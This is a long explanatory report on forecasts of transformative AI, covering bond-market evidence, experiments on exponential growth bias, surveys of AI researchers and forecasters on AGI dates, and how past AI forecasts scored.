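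The link between growth and interest rates has some support. Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. None of the forecasts was close to 30% growth, though, and the theory has exceptions. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. Another exception involves new products. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A person who expects to be able to buy an extra 50 years of healthy life in 2035 has an excellent reason to save, however rich everyone will be. Neither exception applies to the expectation of extinction, which should raise rates in all these models.

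### How bond markets react to AI news

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied American government bond yields around the dates of 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors saw each release as bringing explosive growth or extinction closer. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

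On the simplest model, the fall in yields means that a typical AI release lowered investors' forecasts of growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for better AI to do either. Yields could also fall while investors become more optimistic. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save much of what they earn, or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also tries to explain the fall in yields, and doubts that investors are simply becoming more pessimistic about growth.

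Economic models differ on whether expectations of transformative AI should raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to be wealthy when AI arrives, because wealth determines how much AI labour each will control. In this model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. But Andrews and Farboodi cite later work by Maresca in which good news about AI lowers bond yields, because the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out to shareholders.

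Real rates have risen. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that many estimates of the US natural rate, the real rate once temporary disturbances have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. A 10% chance of explosive growth would add roughly the same amount. But over the three days around each AI release, the changes in their own estimates added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. AI news on those dates therefore cannot explain the rise, although investors may learn about AI at other times.

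A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bonds might at last be starting to reflect AI, but noted that oil prices had pushed up inflation. Heavy spending on data centres would also raise rates, because companies compete for the money, so higher rates would not prove that investors expect a transformation. Low rates would not prove that it is far off either. A trader who was sure that rates would soar could profit by selling long-term bonds, so their current price suggests that few people with much money are sure. But investors may find 30% growth as absurd as other people do. If they have dismissed it for that reason, bond prices reflect the same disbelief and are not independent evidence for it.

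## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

People may find explosive growth absurd partly because they misjudge how large an exponentially growing quantity becomes. This error is called exponential growth bias, and psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1970s, using invented statistics, interest rates and epidemics. Some writers on AI think the bias explains why so many people reject short timelines.

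### Continuing a series of numbers

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment in 1975. Participants saw how an index had grown over several years and predicted a later value by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give a similar series for the years 1971 to 1975:

3, 7, 20, 55, 148

Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants in the 1975 study gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

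Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a simple formula. If the quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw graphs. In the series above, b is 1. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and would predict about 400 for 1980. Adding 93 each year, the increase between the last two numbers, gives 613. People can therefore underestimate exponential growth by more than they would if they continued the series in a straight line.

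Wagenaar and Timmers found that seeing more data points doesn't help people extrapolate exponential growth (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, 1978). Earlier results had suggested that people underestimate the growth factor and then apply it consistently, so they mostly misjudge how fast the series grows.

The 1975 study is not very reliable on its own, and its exact percentages deserve little weight. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and uses it to show how easily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth. But later experiments with different designs have found the same bias.

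Exponential change is much easier to judge when the series falls instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each. Among those who predicted a future value, the best quarter were about right. The median student took account of more than half of the true rate of change, compared with about a fifth for rising series. A country's growing population can also be presented as a falling series, by stating it as land per person.

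The two forms also differ in how believable they are. The series 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403 is the first one run backwards from 1980, and the best prediction for five years later is 3. Timmers and Wagenaar remark that many readers will find the rise to 22,026 much harder to believe than the fall to 3. The growth rate is the same, so part of the disbelief must come from the presentation. Someone explaining AI progress could likewise say that the cost of a given ability falls by two thirds each year, rather than that efficiency triples. That might make the forecast easier to accept, but it would add no evidence that the trend will continue.

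### Compound interest, education and payment

Errors about money are useful to researchers, who can compare them with people's actual finances. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone who answers $1,200 might call this 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start.

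Nearly all respondents (98%) underestimated the rate. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences. However, answers also depend on whether people understand instalments and know typical interest rates, so the question is an imperfect measure of exponential growth bias.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured the bias more directly. They recruited 569 people from a nationally representative American panel and asked each ten questions about investments. One question was how much an investment that doesn't grow would have to be worth to match the final value of $100 growing at 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673. Someone who ignores compounding adds $10 twenty times and says $300.

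Levy and Tasoff gave each person an accuracy score *a*, assuming that the person thinks one dollar at interest rate *i* grows over T periods to

(1 + *a*i)^T + (1 − *a*)iT

A score of 1 means the person accounts for compounding correctly, and a score of 0 means they ignore it completely. A third of participants scored 0, and only 4% scored about 1. The median was 0.53, which corresponds to an answer of about $375 to the question above.

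These participants had a week to answer, could use calculators or ask friends, and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. Small payments therefore do not remove the bias, but Levy and Tasoff paid everyone, so their results can't show whether payment reduces it. The most common error on individual questions was zero, probably because some people used a calculator.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetic mistakes from a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works. A calculator can fix arithmetic mistakes, but it can't help people who don't know what to calculate. The researchers also found that people strongly overestimate their own accuracy, and someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it.

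Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between people's education and how accurately they judged exponential growth. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), the protocol for a review of the research, notes that the bias occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics. Mathematical training may still help people learn from an explanation. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, 2023), people with a better mathematical education did no better than others at first but improved more after a short intervention.

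### Ten doublings in 30 days

An invented epidemic shows how large the error can be. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele described a country with 974 cases of a disease that grows by 26% a day, or doubles every three days. Thirty days contain ten doublings, so the number of cases at the end is

974 × 2^10 = 997,376

A person who thinks linearly sees 974 new cases in the first three days and expects the same increase in every later three-day period. After ten periods, this gives 974 + 10 × 974 = 10,714 cases, about 1% of the true number.

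Schonger and Sele, in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), put the question to 227 students. Some learned the daily growth rate and others the doubling time:

| | Cases after 30 days |
|---|---|
| Linear guess | 10,714 |
| Median answer, students told "26% a day" | 15,000 |
| Median answer, students told "doubles every three days" | 256,000 |
| True value | about 1 million |

The students who were given the growth rate did barely better than the linear guess. Their median answer was six doublings too low, so it would have been correct for about day 12 instead of day 30. Those who were given the doubling time came much closer, though two thirds of them still showed the bias. Their median answer was about two doublings too low and would have been correct for day 24. Forecasters who describe AI progress by its doubling time, as METR does, are therefore using the more helpful of the two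 descriptions.

Slower growth produced smaller errors. When cases doubled every eight days, the students who knew the doubling time gave a median estimate of 15,000, slightly above the correct 13,105.

### What corrected the error during Covid

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of American participants, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first study, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated growth over the period by 46%.

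In the second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. This made their estimates more accurate, though still too low. In the third study, all participants saw the current number of cases and the doubling time, and estimated the number of cases 15 days later. Half of them first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who answered immediately.

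Both methods also slightly increased support for social distancing. A statistical analysis of the third study suggested that support rose because people expected more cases. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. Levy and Tasoff, for example, had shown some participants a graph of compound growth beneath each question, and it made no difference. Lammers and colleagues think their methods worked because the virus was a serious personal threat that was constantly in the news. It may also have helped that the steps matched the doubling time exactly, so participants only had to keep doubling.

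### Whether people can read logarithmic charts

A logarithmic chart turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people are good at extending. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they continued linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy.

The pandemic prompted researchers to test whether logarithmic charts avoid this problem. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) asked 122 people to predict the course of an epidemic. Those who saw logarithmic charts were much more accurate, and were about right for growth rates near 31%. On ordinary charts, people underestimated growth most when the chart also showed a more advanced epidemic, presumably because larger numbers on the same axis make the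 early part of a curve look flat.

But people can extend a line correctly without understanding what its height means. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people made better predictions with logarithmic charts but misread them when describing the data. They underestimated growth on ordinary charts and overestimated it on logarithmic ones. The usual charts of AI progress, including METR's, have a logarithmic scale, so their readers may well overestimate growth, though by less than they would underestimate it on an ordinary chart.

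### The claim that the bias explains disbelief about AI

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He contrasted the "intuitive linear view", in which technology keeps advancing at its present pace, with a "historical exponential view", in which the pace itself increases. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The ten decades of this century would then bring 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, or about 20,000 years in all, compared with 100 under the linear view.

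Someone who accepts Kurzweil's claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, but still expects a century to bring only 100 years of progress at today's rate, has made the mistake that the experiments measure. But nobody can count technological progress the way hospitals count infections. A reader who doubts the doubling itself disagrees with Kurzweil about history, and correcting the reader's arithmetic will not settle that disagreement.

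Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, compared AI with the early weeks of Covid in his September 2025 blog post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He recalled that politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as a remote possibility after the trend had made it obvious. He argued that people now see an AI system make mistakes and wrongly conclude that it will never do the task well. He extrapolated METR's trend to predict that AI would be able to work on its own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's central estimate, at a 50% success rate, had passed eight hours by February.

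Covid is a fair example of how quickly a small number can become large. According to Lammers and colleagues, infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000 during March 2020, which is roughly twelve doublings. The following weeks fit Schrittwieser's argument less well. If cases had continued to double every three days, they would have reached 6.4 million by mid-April, but the official count was only about a tenth of that. Growth slowed partly because people stayed at home. Anyone who predicted at the end of March that there would be far fewer than 6.4 million cases was right, even if they had simply miscalculated the growth.

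### Bias or doubt

The experiments usually tell participants that growth will continue. Timmers and Wagenaar began their questions with "If nothing will stop this decreasing trend". The dispute about AI is over whether something will stop the trend.

Doubt that growth will continue can look exactly like bias. Suppose a student forecasting Schonger and Sele's epidemic gives a 30% chance that cases double ten times and a 70% chance that they double five times and then stop. The student's median forecast is 974 × 2^5, or about 31,000 cases. An experimenter would mark this as only 3% of the correct answer, even though the student calculated correctly.

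Two separate questions would distinguish the explanations. METR's time horizon was about 16 hours in March 2026. A researcher could ask a sceptic how long it would be in March 2028 if it kept doubling every four months, and then how likely that is. Six doublings would make it 1,024 hours. A sceptic who says 64 hours, by adding 8 hours every four months, has shown the bias. One who says about 1,000 hours but gives the trend a 10% chance of lasting has not shown it, and will need evidence about the limits on growth.

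The bias could in principle explain even the latest dates. Someone who added 8 hours to the horizon every four months, instead of doubling it, would expect it to reach a work-year in 2108 rather than July 2028. But few people who publish late dates are likely to have made such a crude mistake. Todd found that superforecasters, who routinely work with probabilities and growth rates, also underestimated recent progress. A more plausible explanation is that they doubted the trend would last, though a bias that affects trained mathematicians may also affect forecasters when they rely on intuition.

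Very few experiments from 2024 to 2026 show people AI trends or short timelines and then measure whether their beliefs change. None appears to have tested whether correcting exponential growth bias makes people expect transformative AI sooner. The step-by-step method that Lammers and colleagues used would be easy to adapt by having participants estimate METR's time horizon in four-month steps. If this raised their estimates for 2028 but left their dates for transformative AI unchanged, the bias would be real but would not explain their doubts about short timelines. For now, the claim that the bias causes disbelief about AI depends on an analogy with epidemics and interest rates.

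### When people expect too much

People also make the opposite error and overestimate how much AI helps. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR consulted had predicted even larger gains, of nearly 40%.

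METR studied only 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers' misjudgment is more striking, because they got the direction of the effect wrong even after using the tools themselves for hours.

METR's unfinished follow-up, described in 2026, suggests that the tools have improved. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many participants withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

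The programmers in the first trial misjudged how useful AI was at the time, which is a different mistake from misjudging how fast it improves. Someone can make both mistakes and still produce a forecast that is about right, because the errors can cancel. For example, they might think AI can already manage tasks four times as long as it really can, then underestimate growth over the next ten doublings by a factor of four, as the typical student given the doubling time did.

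## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public

Experiments on growth show how intuition can go wrong, while surveys record when people expect transformative AI. Some surveys include several wordings of the same question, which shows how much the answers depend on wording.

### Current forecasts

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but Portfolio notes that respondents had answered in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts, listed its dates in July. The online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui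 mai mare risc al AI*.

| Answers from | Group | Milestone and definition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Full automation: machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
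| April–May 2026 | Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI: AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters (same panel) | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| July 2026 | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | "Weakly general AI": one system passes tests of conversation, reasoning, mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
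| July 2026 | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | "First general AI system": harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | AGI: AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for | 2031 or earlier |
| 2025 | The public | Share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 | 10% (experts: 18%) |

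Differing definitions explain some of the spread, but not why the expert panel gives a later date than AI Impacts' researchers. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and the panel's AGI doesn't, so AGI should come first. The panel also answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress. So either its members are more sceptical than the researchers, or the two methods of asking produce different dates.

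Metaculus forecasters also moved their median date for AGI, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Metaculus date of October 2032 suggests that they have stopped moving it earlier, at least on what appears to be the same question.

In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 68 people (66%). Yet 54 of the 103 respondents said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 people must be in both groups. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but few people can know when a discovery will come. With only 103 respondents, chance alone could shift these percentages by about ten points.

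The public tends to expect less AI progress than experts do. Members of the public predicted less progress than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 71% of forecasts, as Portfolio reports, and the median expert predicted much less than the heads of the leading AI companies. Portfolio also cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. This result doesn't show when people expect advanced AI, since someone who dreads it can still expect it soon.

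### How the researchers' median moved

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so the wording cannot explain changes from one round to the next:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Years away | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

(Some sources give 2059 for the second survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the underlying figure as 36.6 years.)

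Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than one, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts invited authors from six journals and conferences in 2023, up from two in earlier surveys, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. The shift therefore came from researchers changing their minds rather than from the wider sample.

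It is less clear what they based the change on. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or finding security flaws in software. The dates for these tasks came forward by only one year on average. A smaller change is natural, since most of the dates were less than a decade away. But the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016 had moved later since then, while the date for machines doing everything had moved earlier. Respondents don't seem to work out the general date from their dates for specific tasks.

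A 2019 academic survey questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their collective forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, while researchers answering for the first time gave 2060. The field's median can therefore look steady even when a group of researchers within it changes its forecast by more than a decade.

### One event and two dates

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to predict either when all tasks could be automated or when all occupations could be. The median answers were 69 years apart, although the two milestones are nearly the same event. A gap has appeared in all four surveys and was widest in 2022, at 104 years.

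AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents received probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received years and supplied the probabilities. The raw median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski has compiled, show both effects:

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance reach 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
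| What is the chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

When researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks, they typically answered 20. When they were instead given a number of years and asked for the probability, they typically put it at 50% only for 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got 17 years for the first version of the question and 34 for the second.

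The same thing happened with individual jobs. When asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. When asked instead for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of other respondents chose 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that people who think full automation will never happen can enter 0% when asked for a probability, while asking them for the year in which the chance will reach 90% presumes that it will. Some respondents entered enormous numbers instead, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years.

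### Whether respondents have a considered view

Most respondents probably made their estimates on the spot, based on whatever came to mind. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes and covers many other subjects, and the typical answers are round numbers such as 20, 50 and 100 years.

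The average of many hasty guesses can still be accurate if the errors are random and cancel out, but errors caused by a question's wording don't cancel, because they push everyone in the same direction. The surveys are therefore weaker evidence for 2042 in particular than for a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates.

The occupations question might have brought out intuitive disbelief. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine replacing a surgeon may find full automation harder to believe than someone asked about the more abstract "every task". The distribution of answers partly fits this explanation. Adamczewski found that answers about full automation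 by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, while answers about all tasks did not.

The question about occupations may also have prompted more careful answers. The date of full automation depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate, so someone who has tried to think of that occupation may give a better answer than someone who hasn't. The researchers asked about all tasks might have overlooked the hard cases. They were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the others were not, but it is hard to see how that could explain a 69-year difference.

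Other answers suggest that researchers do not always react with disbelief when a question spells out dramatic consequences. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some of them to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and to estimate the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. People who found such a speedup absurd would have given a much lower 30-year figure.

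Nobody has separated these explanations, but a survey could do so by asking some respondents to name the hardest task before they date the automation of all tasks, and asking others about all occupations without giving examples. If naming the hardest task was enough to push the date back by decades, the more flattering explanation would be more plausible. If the list of familiar jobs accounted for most of the difference, disbelief would be more likely.

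Answers to a separate question in the 2023 survey slightly support the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the tasks question and far from the 93 from the occupations question. But reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, and the last part of the distance may be the slowest.

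Adamczewski combines answers to the questions about tasks and occupations and gets a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The combined estimate stops commentators from picking the date they prefer, and he finds that they have reported the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. However, 2073 lies between two very different answers and may not represent what either group thinks.

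### Who answers and what the question suggests

For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which it could use 1,580. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. A low response rate matters only if the people who reply have different views from those who don't, and AI Impacts has tried to prevent this. In 2023 it paid respondents $50 and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

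The remaining biases probably make the median somewhat too late. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at these companies. Company staff see more of the newest systems, though they also have more to gain from optimism. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond in 2023, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. People who work on AI safety are probably keener to take part, which would make the median earlier,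 but they can be only a small share of the respondents.

The age of the answers is a larger problem. They were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate nearly all the evidence that has since led other forecasters to change their estimates.

Examples and answer formats can also act as anchors, pulling answers towards particular values. In one experiment, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts knows of no other study with so large an effect, and the question was about extinction rather than dates. But respondents may also infer which dates are reasonable from a timeline survey that offers 10, 20 and 40 years as reference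 points.

Thinking for longer doesn't seem to bring the dates forward. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that they wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Yet they give later dates for an easier milestone than AI Impacts' respondents give for a harder one. The two groups have different members, so this comparison can't show whether longer thought would change the answers of AI Impacts' respondents.

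### Always about 20 years away

People often dismiss all such dates on the grounds that experts have always said AI was 20 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest an audience but far enough away that they will probably have retired before anyone can check.

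The finding is limited because nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside the window, and people who publish a date are a self-selected group. A cluster at 20 years also cannot show that the latest predictions are wrong, because if human-level AI ever arrives, any prediction of "20 years" made 20 years earlier will have been right.

AI Impacts' surveys don't follow this pattern. Between 2016 and 2024, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier, whereas it would have moved eight years later if researchers had always thought it equally far off. However, the last two medians were 24 and 18 years away, both inside Armstrong and Sotala's window, and researchers who had to name a year in 2023 gave a median raw answer of exactly 20 years. A sceptic who thinks researchers have now settled on a comfortable distance should expect the date to move later by about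 a year every year from now on, which the next survey will help test.

### Ord's case for planning around the spread

The groups' medians range from 2028 to 2098. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in 2026, Toby Ord argues that people should respond to such disagreement by spreading their own probabilities widely, rather than adopting the date of the group they find most convincing. Anyone who is confident of a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the other informed people are wrong, even though they come from different fields and have evidence that no single person can judge well. Many of them are also very uncertain themselves. Ord compares forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo's forecast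 has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

Part of the spread in survey answers comes from how the questions were worded, and that part is no reason to be uncertain about AI. But people who answered the same question also disagreed widely. When respondents in 2023 estimated the chance of machines doing every task within 40 years, the 15th percentile answer was 10% and the 85th percentile answer was 95%.

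One can also take Ord's argument too far. Disagreement among forecasters doesn't mean they all deserve equal weight, and new evidence can justify a narrower range. METR's study of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to concentrate its forecasts on 2027, but its members were still unsure enough to need a plan for later dates.

Ord warns policymakers against two responses to uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which may not happen until transformative AI arrives and only hurried measures are possible. As an alternative, Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan, such as AI that completes software projects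 of several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least ready. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may focus on early arrival too much. If transformative AI comes in 2035, different governments may be in power, different companies may lead the field, and policies designed around today's conditions may no longer fit. Slow projects such as training researchers or founding a new field would have had time to produce results. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much influence. But he estimates an 80% chance that transformative AI will not arrive within that time.

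## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but the same forecasters have also predicted test scores, costs and revenue, and many of those predictions can now be checked. In most scored AI forecasts since 2021, AI improved faster than the forecasters expected. But the field also has a long history of confident predictions that failed because progress was slower than predicted.

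### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Participants stopped revising their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

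The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results that happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
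| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, years before either group's median date.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Under Bayes' rule, each result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of two to four. If the four results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65. But better language models caused most of this progress, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the combined factor is probably much closer to that of a single result than to 65. The experts' figures may also depend on very few people, because only five to nine AI specialists answered some of the tournament's other AI questions.

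Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The climate experts and AI experts were different people, but both groups expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did. The AI experts' better scores may therefore be partly due to a general optimism among experts about their own fields, which happened to be right about AI.

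Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated laypeople. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of always predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so predicting no change would have done well on them, though it would have missed every AI result in the table. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a great deal, but even the medians did not clearly beat extending the trend.

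### Forecasts of spending on training

The tournament's participants also forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2024, 2030 and 2050. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar calculated the yearly growth implied by their answers and compared it with Epoch AI's extrapolation of past costs. Later measurements of actual growth differ. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg found a slower rise of roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year.

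| Source | Growth in training cost per year |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024–2050 | 6.4–11% |
| Tournament experts, 2024–2050 | 5.7–19.5% |
| Epoch AI's extrapolation, 2023 | 34–91% |
| Measured by Poleg | about 100% |
| Measured by Cottier and colleagues | 140% |
| Measured by Epoch AI | 250% |

The forecast ranges are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's is an 80% interval and the others are closer to 90%. An average growth rate up to 2050 should also reflect a slowdown once training runs become too expensive. But growth of 6.4–11% a year multiplies spending by only 5 to 15 over 26 years. By Poleg's count, costs rose by about that much in a little over three years.

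Superforecasters also started from too low a figure, expecting the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released when they finished forecasting, had probably already cost more than that, and GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million in 2024. At 11% growth a year from $35 million, spending would not have reached $400 million until 2047. Both groups expected the largest run of 2030 to cost $100–180 million, according to a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog where Cotra writes. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, which it released in 2025.

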